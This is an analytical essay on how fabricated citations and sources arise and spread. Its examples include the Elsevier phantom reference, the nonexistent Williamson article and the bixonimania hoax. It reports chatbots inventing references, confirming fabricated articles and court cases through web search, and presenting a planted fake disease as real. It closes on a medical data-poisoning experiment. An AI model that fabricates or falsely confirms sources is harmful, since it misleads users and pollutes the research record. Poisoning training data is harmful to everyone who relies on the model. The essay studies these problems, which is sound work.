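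Few of these sourcing problems may have involved an invented source. The 31 percent covers missing and misleading attributions as well as incorrect ones, so an answer could fail by naming no source. A companion guide by the EBU and BBC lists "hallucinated sources or links" as one of several kinds of sourcing error.

The second audit separates invented sources from misused ones. Wiki Education, which trains new Wikipedia editors, many of them university students, published it in January 2026 as *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*. The organisation's staff ran all 3,078 new articles from its programmes since 2022 through Pangram, a commercial detector of machine-written text. Pangram flagged 178 of them, none from before ChatGPT's release. About half the staff then spent a month checking the flagged articles against their sources.

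Wiki Education had expected to find many nonexistent sources, but only 7 percent of the flagged articles, about 12, had any. More than two-thirds failed verification because they contained sentences that the cited sources did not support. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed. Fan and colleagues found a similar gap between whether sources exist and whether they support the text in leading models that search the web. Wiki Education did not report the same check on unflagged articles, so its result does not show how much worse the machine-written ones were.

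Wiki Education now runs its participants' edits through Pangram and warns those whose text the program flags. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) reports that the flagged share of the content its students add has fallen since its peak in spring 2025 to just above 10 percent. In March 2026 the editors of the English Wikipedia banned chatbot text but still allowed AI translation, which can damage sound sourcing. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* describes translated articles in which sources had changed and whole paragraphs cited unrelated material.

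### How much text is machine-written

A larger share of machine-written text creates more opportunities for invented sources. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran the AI detector Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. Pangram labelled 5.2 percent as AI-generated and another 4.0 percent as a mixture of human and machine writing. The combined share was 1.7 percent at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3 percent at smaller ones.

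Russell and colleagues then fact-checked 100 articles labelled as AI-generated and 100 labelled as human-written. They found at least one false claim in 41 of the first group and 5 of the second. Typical errors included fabricated quotations, wrong statistics and wrong dates. For example, a Florida newspaper's story about a Board of Commissioners meeting consisted largely of quotations that do not appear word for word in the transcript. Machine-written quotations are not always invented, however. The researchers also found an AI-generated quotation in a human reporter's article, and they think the source probably supplied it in that form.

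The best estimate for the web as a whole comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026). They drew a random sample of 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots dated 2019 to 2026, and scored them with an open version of Pangram and, for English pages, a second detector. They corrected for both detectors' errors with a method similar to the Rogan–Gladen formula, but used separate error rates for different languages and kinds of site. They estimate that about 24 percent of pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited. This share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, then by 8.1 points a year.

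Most of the growth came from obscure sites, such as those of small businesses. In August 2026 the machine-written share was 27.5 percent among the sites with the fewest links from important pages and 11.6 percent among the best-connected. These figures cover all pages in a snapshot, old and new. Visokay and colleagues also cite the marketing firm Graphite, which found that the machine-written share of newly published English articles rose steeply and then stayed about level from early 2025 to early 2026. The two findings are compatible because the share among all pages keeps rising towards the share among new pages even after the latter levels off.

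Nearly all these studies rely on some version of Pangram, so a systematic fault in it would affect them all. False alarms seem rare. Russell and colleagues found that Pangram flagged only 5 of 5,029 newspaper opinion pieces from before December 2022. But when they ran a rival detector on 500 of the news articles that Pangram had flagged, it classified 108 as human-written. The number of machine-written texts that Pangram misses is less certain, and Wiki Education says it has no good way to estimate that number.

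### No rate for invented experts

Nobody seems to have checked a random sample of news articles for invented experts. Waugh and Ponsford came closest, working with NeoMam Studios, a firm that campaigns against deceptive public relations. They took the 50 most recent articles with phrases such as "expert warns" from each of five British tabloids. In the 250 articles they found 24 experts, or 9.6 percent, who did not exist, left no trace online or were not named.

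Waugh and Ponsford chose the five titles because all had published fakes before, and the phrases because press releases often use them, so the sample was not random. Their count of 24 also combines three outcomes that an auditor would count separately. For this narrow kind of article, 9.6 percent is therefore closer to an upper limit than an estimate. The true rate could still be higher, because a fake persona with a convincing website would have passed the check.

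NeoMam, working with *Press Gazette*, reported that 33 percent of experts in such articles were "untraceable", a much higher figure. The figure is higher because NeoMam used a looser definition, which also covered real people who show no sign of the expertise they claim, such as a digital marketer who gives gardening advice. The rate was 46 percent in home and gardening sections and 15 percent in finance. Newspapers that describe a third of experts as fake are therefore including real people in that count.

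The American fact-check allows a rough ceiling for newspapers in general. Assume that the 200 articles were typical of their groups, and that mixed articles contain false claims as often as AI-generated ones. The share of all articles with at least one false claim is then

0.0524 × 0.41 + 0.0398 × 0.41 + 0.9085 × 0.05 ≈ 8.3 percent

Invented experts are one kind of false claim, so if the fact-checkers would have caught them, they appear in at most about 8 percent of articles. With samples of only 100, that limit could be as high as 15 percent. The true rate is probably far lower, because the 8.3 percent also includes every wrong date and statistic, and more than half of it comes from articles that the detector labelled as human-written.

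The 24 percent figure for machine-written web pages puts no useful bound on how many pages contain fake citations. Multiplying it by the 7 percent of flagged Wikipedia articles with fake sources would not help, because Wikipedia requires its editors to cite sources, while the website of a dog-walking service or a pizza restaurant may cite none.

A fairly small random sample would improve on all of this. Suppose an auditor drew 1,000 quoted experts at random from a year of newspaper articles, searched for each using the protocol for people described earlier, and found that all were real. The upper limit of the Wilson interval for the rate of invented experts would then be below 0.4 percent.

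## Traced cases of false sources being repeated

To learn how false sources get from one text into the next, someone has to pick one and search for the texts that repeat it. A random sample would show only how common invented sources are. The search results are easiest to interpret when the source has a detail unlikely to be invented twice, such as an odd word or an arbitrary page number. Without one, two texts may share a false source because two chatbots generated it independently.

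### The sample reference in Elsevier's author guidelines

Years before ChatGPT, the publisher Elsevier made up a reference to show authors how to format a journal article. The reference was to "The art of writing a scientific article" by Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton, published in 2000 in volume 163 of the *Journal of Science Communications*. Pieter Kroonenberg, a retired Dutch professor of statistics, noticed it in a journal's guidelines because he once had a colleague called Van de Geer. He looked for the article but could not find it. The journal with the closest name was an Italian one that started only in 2002.

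*The mystery of the phantom reference* (Harzing and Kroonenberg, 2017) reports that on 24 October 2017 the Web of Science, a commercial citation index, listed 398 papers citing the phantom article. Nearly 90 percent were conference papers. Almost two-thirds of those conference papers appeared in Procedia, Elsevier's series of conference proceedings, for which the conference organisers handle peer review. That is roughly 240 of the 85,000 papers in the series, or about 0.3 percent.

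Anne-Wil Harzing, who studies research metrics, used the position of the Van der Geer reference in papers' reference lists to work out how it got there. She read 12 of the most cited papers containing it, and it was listed first in six and last in three. She then found a conference website that still offered its template, a file laid out like a finished article for authors to overwrite with their own text. The template ended with the Van der Geer reference as an example. Some authors had evidently left it in, and a few had also left in the template's sample references to a book and a chapter.

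Most of the 398 papers therefore probably took the reference straight from a template, either Elsevier's own or one that another conference had based on it. They do not form a chain in which each author copied from the one before. Later changes at Elsevier fit the template explanation. In February 2017 the publisher stopped accepting new proposals for the two Procedia series that had produced most of the citations, and the yearly count fell from 74 in 2016 to 19 by late October 2017. Elsevier also changed the year in the sample to 2010, and papers citing the 2010 version began to appear.

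The template does not fully explain why eight of the 12 papers also cited the article in their text, for statements on unrelated subjects such as blood pressure or semiconductors. Harzing suspects a fault in the typesetting software combined with numbered references, which make such errors hard to see. For example, if a leftover sample reference is number 1 in the list, a sentence meant to cite another work as number 1 will cite the sample instead. Two of the eight papers, published in different journals, were nearly identical word for word, so the reference may have been copied from one to the other.

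*The phantom reference strikes again* (Harzing, 2019) reported that the nonexistent work had by then been cited more than 500 times. Nineteen journal articles from 2018 and 2019 cited it. Harzing could read 11 of them in full, and eight of those used it to support an unrelated statement. In six of those eight, it was the first entry in the reference list.

This case is well documented as human copying from a template, which required no language model, although Harzing did not ask the authors what they had done. A more recent case has a similar origin, but it is less clear how the false reference got into the document. *Education report calling for ethical AI use contains over 15 fake sources* describes a reference in a Canadian education report that matches an example in a University of Victoria style guide. The guide warns on its first page that many of its citations are fictitious. A person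 could have copied the example, but a chatbot could also have found the guide in a search or learned the example in training.

### How a citation becomes a database record

Harzing could count the citing papers because the Web of Science lets users search for references that it has not matched to any article. According to Tay, a citation index extracts the reference lists from the documents it collects, tries to match each reference to a document in its collection, and counts the matches. The matching has to tolerate misspelt names and abbreviated journal titles, and some references still match nothing.

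When papers cite a source that doesn't exist, Google Scholar often creates a citation-only record for it. The title appears with the label "[CITATION]", usually without a link. There is no abstract, because Google never had the document. The software takes the author, year and journal from the papers that cite the work. The record also shows a citation count, which rises as more papers cite it.

These records are useful for real works that scholars have cited, such as books that exist only in print and Tay's own blog posts. But the software relies only on other people's references, so it cannot distinguish a rare book from an article that nobody wrote. Tay guesses that Google Scholar creates a record only after several papers have cited a work.

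Copies of the records also reach library search systems, reference managers and academic social networks. Some publishing platforms add a library link to every reference in an article. The link for a fabricated reference can open what looks like an ordinary catalogue entry, with an option to order the item from another library.

OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, two indexes that many AI research tools rely on, appear to show only references that match a document they hold, so a fabricated reference gets no entry of its own. However, a program that matches too loosely may attach it to a real paper with a similar title. Google Scholar also produces such false matches. Naddaf and Quill recount that Cabanac learned of the distorted reference in the dental journal when Google Scholar notified him that someone had cited his work.

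Citation-only records, which have multiplied since 2024, can also mislead researchers counting fabricated references. In the Dutch audit, Veerbeek's team accepted a reference if one of Google Scholar's first five results had a title at least 90 percent similar. Unless their program skipped citation-only records, the audit would have missed the fabricated references that had spread furthest.

### "Education governance and datafication"

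In December 2025 the education researcher Ben Williamson, who edits a journal, received a manuscript that cited an article under his name that he did not recognise. *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (Williamson, 2026) gives the reference as "Education governance and datafication", *European Educational Research Journal*, 2021. Williamson had published in that journal and worked on all three subjects in the title, but he had never written the article. A web search turned up a second version of the reference, dated 2022, which named the journal as *Education and Information Technologies* and listed Nelli Piattoeva as co-author. The two have written together, but they did not write that article. Williamson then found more on Google Scholar.

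This is the nonexistent paper that Tay examined, and Google Scholar credited it with 43 citations. A language model is now a more likely origin than the human error suggested by two citing papers dated 2019 and 2021. A reader who commented on Tay's article checked 41 of the 44 citing works that Google Scholar listed by then. One was dated 31 December 2023, and all the others were from 2024 or later, mostly 2025. The journal's own data gave 2025 as the submission date of the "2021" article. The only citation from 2019 that the reader found was to another work by one of the two authors. Three works remain unchecked, but there is no longer any good evidence that the reference is older than ChatGPT.

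The reader also found that the papers cited at least 30 different references, to more than a dozen journals and academic publishers. Nine were to nonexistent Routledge books with varying subtitles and years. Four were to supposed entries in an Oxford encyclopedia of education, each with its own fabricated DOI. Only three were identical, all to the nonexistent article in *Education and Information Technologies*. Google Scholar had apparently grouped these versions under one record because their titles were similar.

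The count of 43 citations therefore greatly overstates how often anyone copied the reference. If 41 papers contain at least 30 versions, at most 11 papers can have copied their version unchanged from another of the 41. Authors sometimes alter a reference as they copy it, but they are unlikely to turn a journal article into a Routledge book by accident. The variety suggests that many of the versions were invented separately. The title consists of stock terms from Williamson's field, so a model asked for sources on data in school policy could easily generate it more than once. Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* summarises a study of this reference that also treats the versions as predictable combinations of real authors, journals, dates and keywords.

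According to Dataconomy, Andrew Heiss, a policy researcher at Georgia State University, traced nonexistent sources through Google Scholar and found dozens of published articles citing variations of them. Dataconomy describes this as false references gaining legitimacy through repetition, but the variations could equally have been invented separately.

In the Williamson case, the database record and the citing papers are documented, but it is a guess that the record led anyone to cite the work. Tay lists this as one of several possible routes, along with copying from another paper's bibliography and repeating what a chatbot found on the web. The three identical references are the most likely to have been copied, though they could also come from models that gave the same answer to similar requests. Nothing in the case suggests that the citation spread through model training.

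The false references also spread beyond obscure journals. The reader found one on IEEE Xplore, the digital library of a large engineering society, and another in an edited volume from CRC Press. One author removed the reference from a revised paper on arXiv, but Google Scholar had not updated its record, so the paper still added to the count.

### When a web search finds only the citations

A chatbot with web access can take such papers as proof that the article they cite exists. When a user asks whether the article is real, the chatbot searches the web for its title. No publisher has a page for the article, so the closest matches are papers that cite it. Their bibliographies list it among real works, in the correct format. Unless the model distinguishes a page that contains the article from one that only mentions it, it will conclude that the article exists.

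The free version of ChatGPT confirmed the nonexistent Williamson and Piattoeva article for Tay. The paid version, which used GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning, sometimes identified the article as fake because its search found a post on the social network Bluesky in which the supposed authors disowned it. But the answer changed with the wording of the question. Another reader of Tay's article reported that Google's AI Overview and the search tool Perplexity had seemed to confirm court cases known to be fabricated.

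If a user publishes an answer that repeats such a reference, the next search will find one more page that cites the false work. The webcomic *xkcd* coined the word "citogenesis" for the same loop on Wikipedia, where a published article repeats an unsourced error and editors then cite that article as the source.

Google Scholar blocks most automated visitors, so a chatbot seldom retrieves a citation-only record directly. It is more likely to find the citing papers or a copy of the record on another site. Tools that search only a curated index avoid most of this problem. Tay later tested 100 references from these academic search tools, such as Elicit, Consensus and Undermind, and found almost no invented ones.

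False confirmation could also affect audits. Veerbeek's team used OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B to search the web, and the model might have accepted a fabricated reference because a page cited it. Tay is unsure whether models can learn to be suspicious, as a librarian would be, when a supposed journal article appears only in reference lists.

In Tay's test, live search brought a false reference into a chat. Nobody has shown that any of the 41 papers got its reference that way.

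### Bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show her students how information gets into a language model. She and her team invented an eye condition, bixonimania, in which too much blue light supposedly turned the eyelids pink. In early 2024 they published two blog posts and two preprints about it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Because the name was new, any later text that describes bixonimania as a condition caused by blue light almost certainly goes back to those posts and preprints.

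The team also made the hoax easy to spot. The lead author's name translates as "the lying loser", and neither his university nor its city exists. One preprint stated that the whole paper was made up, and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues aboard the Starship Enterprise.

By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light, and ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms fitted. Some of these answers were responses to questions that named the disease, and a model with no information about bixonimania could have produced Copilot's sentence from such a question alone. Gemini's answer is stronger evidence that the model had drawn on text about the disease, provided the question did not mention blue light.

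The best evidence comes from conversations in which the user described only symptoms. In *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström told Feltman that the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It proposed bixonimania only after the user had rejected the usual explanations and mentioned long hours at a screen and an interest in blue-light glasses.

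Osmanovic Thunström had designed the hoax with Common Crawl in mind. She expected some filter to catch the preprints and doubted that so few mentions would be enough for chatbots to use the word, so she took their answers as a sign that no such filter existed. But the chatbots are unlikely to have learned the word in training, because developers would have had to collect the pages, filter them, train a model and release it within about three months. A chatbot with web access could repeat the claim as soon as a search engine had indexed the posts. She mentions in the interview that chatbots also use live information from the internet.

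Live search is therefore the better explanation for the April answers, but it is still an inference. Neither Feltman nor Smithsonian magazine reports which pages the chatbots retrieved, or whether anyone asked the same questions with search switched off. Comparing answers with and without search would have largely settled the question in 2024. The results would be harder to interpret today, because a newer model may have learned the word from news coverage of the hoax or from the Wikipedia article about it.

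The hoax also reached the medical literature when a paper in a peer-reviewed journal cited one of the preprints and presented bixonimania as an emerging form of discoloration around the eyes. The journal later retracted the paper. The preprint existed until the server took it down, so the reference was not fabricated in the strict sense, but the preprint's lead author and findings were invented. It is not documented how the researchers who cited the preprint found it. They may have come across it themselves, or a chatbot may have suggested it.

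Osmanovic Thunström believes that the journal paper then made chatbots treat the disease as more credible. That is plausible for a system that ranks peer-reviewed sources above blogs, but she doesn't describe comparing chatbots' answers from before and after the paper appeared.

### Cases chosen because they spread

These cases can't show how often false sources spread, because each became known for having spread, and a fabricated reference that appears only once leaves nothing to trace. Kroonenberg's failed search for an article became a story only because hundreds of papers had cited the article. Tracing references through Google Scholar may add to this bias, because Tay suspects that a work needs several citations before it gets a record there.

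Whether a false reference is caught also depends on whom it names as author. Williamson recognised the false reference at once because it named him and he was the editor, which he notes is when such references are easiest to catch. A reference that credits a nonexistent article to a retired or dead researcher could collect just as many citations before anyone objected.

Bixonimania is partly an exception, since the team chose the false source before knowing what would happen to it. But it was a single hoax on a subject with no other sources, and journalists would have had little reason to report it if the chatbots had ignored it. To estimate how often false sources spread, researchers would have to follow a random sample of newly published fabricated references for several years, whether or not anyone repeated them.

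## Estimating how much repetition is copying

The remedy depends on whether authors copy a fabricated reference from one another or get it separately from chatbots. Better models would produce fewer fabricated references, but they would not stop people from copying existing ones. Long before chatbots, two researchers used misprints to estimate how many scientists copy their references.

### What repeated misprints reveal

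In 2003 Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Read before you cite!*, examined about 4,300 citations of a famous 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless. Of these, 196 contained a misprint, but there were only 45 different misprints, and the most common one appeared 78 times. Authors who take the details from the original will occasionally mistype a page number, but few will mistype it in the same way. Simkin and Roychowdhury concluded that the 151 repeats were copies from other papers' reference lists. They gave the 45 authors who first made each misprint the benefit of the doubt. With *D* distinct misprints and *T* in total, the share of authors who consulted the original is then

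c ≈ D/T = 45/196 ≈ 0.23

This assumes that authors whose citations contain a misprint copy as often as everyone else.

Some of the 45 may also have copied, and made a new mistake while doing so. To allow for this, Simkin and Roychowdhury modelled each new author as finding the work in the reference list of a random earlier paper. The author consults the original with probability *c* and otherwise copies the entry. In both cases the author adds a new misprint with probability *M*. After *N* citations the model predicts *D* = *NM* distinct misprints and, in the long run, *T* = *NM*/(*c* + *M* − *cM*) in total. Solving for *c* gives

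c = (D/T) × (N − T)/(N − D) = 0.23 × 4,104/4,255 ≈ 0.22

The long-run formula isn't accurate for as few as 4,300 citations, and correcting for this as well lowers the estimate to 0.17. In *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, Simkin and Roychowdhury found simple ratios between 0.12 and 0.58 for twelve famous papers. Assuming the same value for all twelve, they estimated it at 0.18.

These figures estimate how often citations were copied, which doesn't show whether the people citing a paper had read it. Simkin and Roychowdhury count as a "reader" anyone who took the citation details from the original paper or another trusted source, such as a major database. Someone can also read a paper and still copy its entry from another reference list. Simkin and Roychowdhury reply that it is simplest to assume copiers had not read the paper, but admit they cannot prove it.

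Another objection is that some misprints are more likely than others, so two authors could make the same one by chance. Simkin and Roychowdhury first put the probability at one in 10,000, which is far too low, because a four-digit page number with one wrong digit has only 36 possible forms. Their later paper allows for a probability of one in 50. At that rate, any particular misprint would account for about 4 of the 196, but they found one that appeared 78 times. Chance could explain those 78 only if authors who made a mistake made that particular one 40 percent of the time.

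Other problems change the estimate only modestly. Some authors repeated their own misprint in several papers, and correcting for this raises the simple ratio from 23 to 29 percent. Simkin and Roychowdhury looked up 88 of the misprinted citations and found that the citation database had introduced 16 of the errors. The share of authors who consult the original should be higher for papers with few citations, because more of the people citing them find the paper directly.

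Simkin and Roychowdhury also cite earlier studies that each followed a single distortion. In one, 34 of 148 papers repeated a wrong title from a well-known book. In another, six of seven papers that quoted a passage by the philosopher Ortega repeated all three changes an earlier article had made to it. Small changes like these could help researchers trace invented quotations as well as references.

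### Why the ratio fails for fabricated references

The 41 papers that cite some version of the nonexistent Williamson article contain at least 30 versions, so *D*/*T* is at least 0.73. Under the interpretation used for misprints, at least 73 percent of the citing authors would have consulted the article, which is impossible because it doesn't exist. The ratio could instead estimate the share of citations that were invented separately, but only if no two inventions are the same and everyone who copies a citation copies it exactly.

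Neither condition holds for fabricated references. A person can mistype a reference in dozens of ways, but a language model may strongly favour one continuation. If the software always picks the most probable token, the same model will normally answer the same prompt with the same reference. It is therefore quite possible for a particular fabricated reference to have a probability of 40 percent, which would be absurd for a misprint. Different models can also produce the same reference, because they learn from much of the same text. These coincidences make *D*/*T* too low, so copying looks more common than it is.

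Errors in copying have the opposite effect, because they make a copied citation look like a separate invention. An author might mistype the year, or ask a chatbot to reformat a bibliography and get back altered details.

How often coincidences occur probably depends on the model. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* classifies 37 percent of the hallucinated references from GPT-5-mini and 29 percent of those from GPT-5-nano as "distant chimeras", which only loosely resemble any real paper. For nearly every other model, the share was between 1 and 3 percent, and most errors distorted an identifiable paper. The real paper determines most of the details, so models that distort the same paper should produce matching references more often than models that combine details freely. Naser's categories do not directly measure how often references match.

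### Spennemann's study of the Williamson reference

Spennemann (2026), summarised in Digital Humanities Now, collected 137 papers that cite the reference in some form and found duplication in nearly 30 percent of cases. If every duplicate were a copy, at most about 30 percent of the papers would have copied their version unchanged, which is close to the maximum of 11 in 41 for the smaller set. The true share could be lower because some duplicates may be coincidences, and it excludes papers that copied the reference but altered it.

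To see how predictable the combination is, Spennemann had AI tools write ten essays on datafication and school governance. Most of the references were genuine or partly accurate, but 9.2 percent were fabricated, and one of these exactly matched the most common version of the Williamson reference. An author who published that essay would appear to have copied the reference from another paper, even if they had never seen a paper that cited it.

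By 2026 the reference was on many web pages, so the model could have found it in a search or learned it in training rather than invented it anew. To attribute the match to invention, Spennemann would have needed a model that had never had access to those pages.

Spennemann also asked ChatGPT 5-mini about the reference. Its output described the reference as genuine with web search off and as nonexistent with search on. The output also included an explanation that the model reconstructs citations from patterns. This is probably true, but a chatbot's description of its own workings is more generated text, so the essays are better evidence.

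### Tests that could separate copying from coincidence

The best evidence of copying is a shared detail that nothing else in the reference would lead a model to produce. A misspelt surname or a stray character from a damaged PDF is much stronger evidence than a shared volume number, which follows from the journal and year. Simkin and Roychowdhury noticed citations that were correct except for a completely different page number, and suspected that the citing authors had taken it from the next entry in the list they were copying. If two papers give a fabricated reference the same page number, and that number belongs to a neighbouring entry in one paper's reference list, coincidence is very unlikely.

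Page ranges are harder to judge. One version that Williamson found gives volume 27, pages 3515–3531, of *Education and Information Technologies*. A model could have guessed those pages once and then guessed them again for another user. Researchers can estimate how likely this is by putting realistic requests to models with search switched off. Suppose that 1,000 requests produce one exact version twice. If 50 authors had made similar requests independently, the expected number to receive that version would be 50 × 0.002 = 0.1, so three papers with it would point to copying. If the version came back 100 times, the expected number would be 5, and three papers would be no evidence of copying at all. (These numbers are invented.)

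For this test, the model's training text must predate the first paper that cites the reference. A newer model may have learned the reference from papers that cite it, which would make the reference look more predictable than it was. The requests given to the model must also resemble what authors asked at the time, which researchers can only guess.

Dates can rule out some copying. If an author submitted a manuscript before another paper with the same reference was public, the author cannot have copied the reference from that paper, though it could have reached both from a third. The relevant dates are when the later paper was submitted and when the earlier one was first posted. Publication dates can mislead, as with the citing article dated 2021 that its journal received in 2025.

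Copying is also more likely when an author cites both the fabricated reference and an earlier paper that contains it, because the author could have copied it from that paper. Several identical references in the same order suggest copying too, but less strongly, because a chatbot may give two people the same reading list.

### A reproduction number for fabricated references

In epidemiology, the reproduction number is the average number of people one infected person infects. For fabricated references, the reproduction number *R* can be defined as the average number of later texts that copy a reference directly from one text containing it. *R* includes copying by a chatbot that finds the text in a search, but not independent invention of the same reference.

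If *R* stays below one, each invention leads on average to

1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R)

texts, including the first. That is 1.25 texts if *R* is 0.2, and 10 if *R* is 0.9. In both cases each reference eventually stops spreading, but the total can still grow if people keep publishing new ones.

In this hypothetical example, authors publish 1,000 newly invented references in the first year, and the number doubles every year. *R* is 0.2, and all copying happens in the year after a text appears.

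| Year | New inventions | Copies | Texts that year | Texts with a reference from year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 200 | 2,200 | 200 |
| 3 | 4,000 | 440 | 4,440 | 40 |
| 4 | 8,000 | 888 | 8,888 | 8 |

The references from the first year have almost stopped spreading by the fourth, while the yearly total has grown almost ninefold. Preventing all copying would have removed only 1,528 of the 16,528 texts. If *R* were 1.2, copying alone would raise the yearly total from 1,000 to 1,728 by the fourth year.

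The number of newly invented references may keep rising. Zhao and colleagues estimate that last authors whose arXiv papers contained hallucinated references had published 62 percent fewer papers before 2023 than comparable authors. By 2025 their output relative to those authors had risen 1.93-fold. The people most likely to publish fabricated references are therefore writing more, which could offset part of the improvement in models. Moderation and peer review remove few of the fabricated references that reach them, so they probably do little to reduce either invention or copying.

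A single count of citing papers cannot show whether *R* is above one. Each copy is made from one earlier text, and each chain of copies starts with a text that was not copied, so the number of copies divided by the number of texts is always below one. For the Kosterlitz–Thouless misprints, this ratio is 151/196, or 0.77. It would stay below one even if the misprints were spreading without limit, because nobody has had time to copy from the newest texts. Measuring *R* requires following texts from the same period until people have largely stopped copying from them.

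An average can also hide a few references that spread widely, as one misprint did in 78 citations. *When Citations Lead Nowhere*, by Han, Manoharan and colleagues, reports at least one unverifiable reference in 69 of more than 3,200 papers, mostly on AI in education. Each citation makes a nonexistent article easier to find, so *R* could rise as a reference collects citations. Most references would then disappear while a few kept spreading. Han and colleagues did not test whether researchers who find such an article in a search system then cite it.

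### How repetition creates authority

A few repetitions can matter a lot if they occur in influential papers. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) traced the belief that β amyloid, a protein associated with Alzheimer's disease, also damages muscle in the disease inclusion body myositis. Greenberg collected 242 papers that discussed the claim, with 675 citations between them, and classified each citation as supportive, neutral or critical.

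Ten of the papers had the most relevant experimental data. Four of them supported the claim and received 94 percent of the citations to this group. The other six weakened or contradicted it. A citation path is a chain of citations from one paper to the next, and a paper that cites a review gains every path that leads on from the review. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, but supportive citation paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. One review article, which reported no new data on the claim, lay on 63 percent of all the paths.

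Authors also stated some claims with more certainty as they repeated them. Several papers stated as fact that β amyloid builds up before other damage appears, but the papers they cited had only suggested it. Nine of the 37 citations for this point led to papers that did not discuss it, and Greenberg calls these dead-end citations. He studied how the belief spread and did not test whether it was true, and a study of one belief cannot show how common these distortions are.

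The sources in Greenberg's network existed, but a fabricated reference has no document behind it to check. If a review uses one to support a claim, later authors may cite the review instead, and the claim will keep spreading after the fabricated reference has dropped out of the citations. *R* would not count any of this spread. The risk is real, since Topaz and colleagues found a higher rate of fabricated references in review articles than in other papers.

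Researchers could look for such cases by mapping the citations for a claim and checking where the chains end. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* does this for two sets of claims about irrigation, with networks of 764 and 2,926 documents, and measures how many citation paths end in a document that gives no source or does not make the claim. Adding a third category, for documents that do not exist, would extend the method to fabricated references.

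### Quantities nobody has measured

No one seems to have measured *R* for fabricated references, in journals or on the web. Nor has anyone measured how often authors and their software alter a reference as they copy it. Researchers would need to know this to recognise copies that no longer match. For the Williamson reference, Tay suspects a mixture of copying, web search and repeated invention, but nobody knows how much each contributed.

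The chance that different authors' realistic requests for sources will produce the same fabricated reference is also unknown. It is probably the easiest of these quantities to estimate, because researchers can still run open-weight models from 2023 without web access and count how often the fabricated references match.

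## Experiments on what models learn from false documents

A fabricated reference in a training corpus could affect the next model in three ways. The model could memorise the reference and reproduce it. It could learn the claim that the reference supposedly supports, and repeat it with or without a source. It could also learn to write references that nobody can check, even on unrelated subjects. If a corpus cited the nonexistent Schleider article, a later model might reproduce its title and page numbers, answer questions as though its supposed findings were established, or invent more references about irrigation.

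A model trained on false documents can memorise fabricated citations, learn false claims, or pick up the habit of fabricating citations, and each effect can occur without the others. Researchers have studied memorisation and false claims in some detail, but have done very little work on the habit of fabrication.

### Memorising a reference

It is not known how often a fabricated reference must appear in training data before a model memorises it, but researchers have measured this for other arbitrary strings. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) examined web addresses that appeared repeatedly in a single training document of OpenAI's early model GPT-2. The largest version of GPT-2 completely memorised an address after 33 occurrences. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) sampled passages with between 2 and 900 copies in the training data. Models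 seldom reproduced passages with only a few copies, and each doubling of the number of copies raised the share reproduced by a similar number of percentage points.

Niimi tested how accurately GPT-4.1 writes references. Of 100 computer science references, 15 were entirely correct, 68 referred to real papers but had wrong details, and 17 matched no known paper. Niimi used Google Scholar citation counts as a stand-in for how often each paper appears in the training text. Accuracy began to improve markedly at about 90 citations, and above about 1,200 the model reproduced entries almost word for word. It got titles and first authors right at lower counts than journals and page numbers, but years were unreliable at all counts. The thresholds are rough, because GPT-4.1 chose the papers and half of them had more than 800 citations.

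If similar thresholds hold for works that do not exist, models will memorise few fabricated references. No single version of the Williamson reference came close to 90 citations. Elsevier's sample reference, with more than 500, falls between Niimi's two thresholds. It would suit Tay's proposed test for old false references, since a model is unlikely to invent an article by Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton. But a model could have learned it from Elsevier's guidelines or from Harzing's articles about the error.

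### How often a fact must appear

A model can also learn a fact from many differently worded sentences without memorising any of them. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, reports that Kandpal and colleagues' models answered a question more accurately when the training text contained more documents relevant to it. Removing those documents before training made the answers less accurate, which shows that the documents caused the difference. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that how often a fact appears in the training text strongly predicts recall across languages, and that this link emerges early in training.

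How often a fact appears does not fully determine whether a model learns it, though. *LMEnt* (2025) reports a loss of 5.2 percent among facts with more than 1,000 mentions and a gain of 8 percent among facts with one to ten. Learning may also depend on when a fact first appears in training and how the text refers to the person or thing it concerns.

Models seem to learn new facts more easily about subjects they already know. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) continued the training of several models on documents with updated facts. The best predictor of success in learning these facts was how often the person or place had appeared in the original training text. The models learned little about rare ones, and they never learned some facts. Models may therefore learn a false claim about a famous researcher more easily than one about an obscure researcher, though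 the study did not test false claims.

Later training can stop a model from stating a fact without removing the fact from the model. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught a model a series of facts and examined those it no longer gave in any answer. After training on repeated statements, these facts kept about 69 percent of the rise in log-probability from the original training. A model that never mentions a false source when asked may therefore still retain traces of it.

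### Small doses of false text

Alber and colleagues at New York University ran the best-known experiment on false claims in pretraining, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 as *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. They replaced 0.001 percent of a model's training data with medical misinformation. That was one million tokens out of 100 billion, or about 2,000 articles, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful completions rose by 4.8 percent while scores on standard benchmarks did not change.

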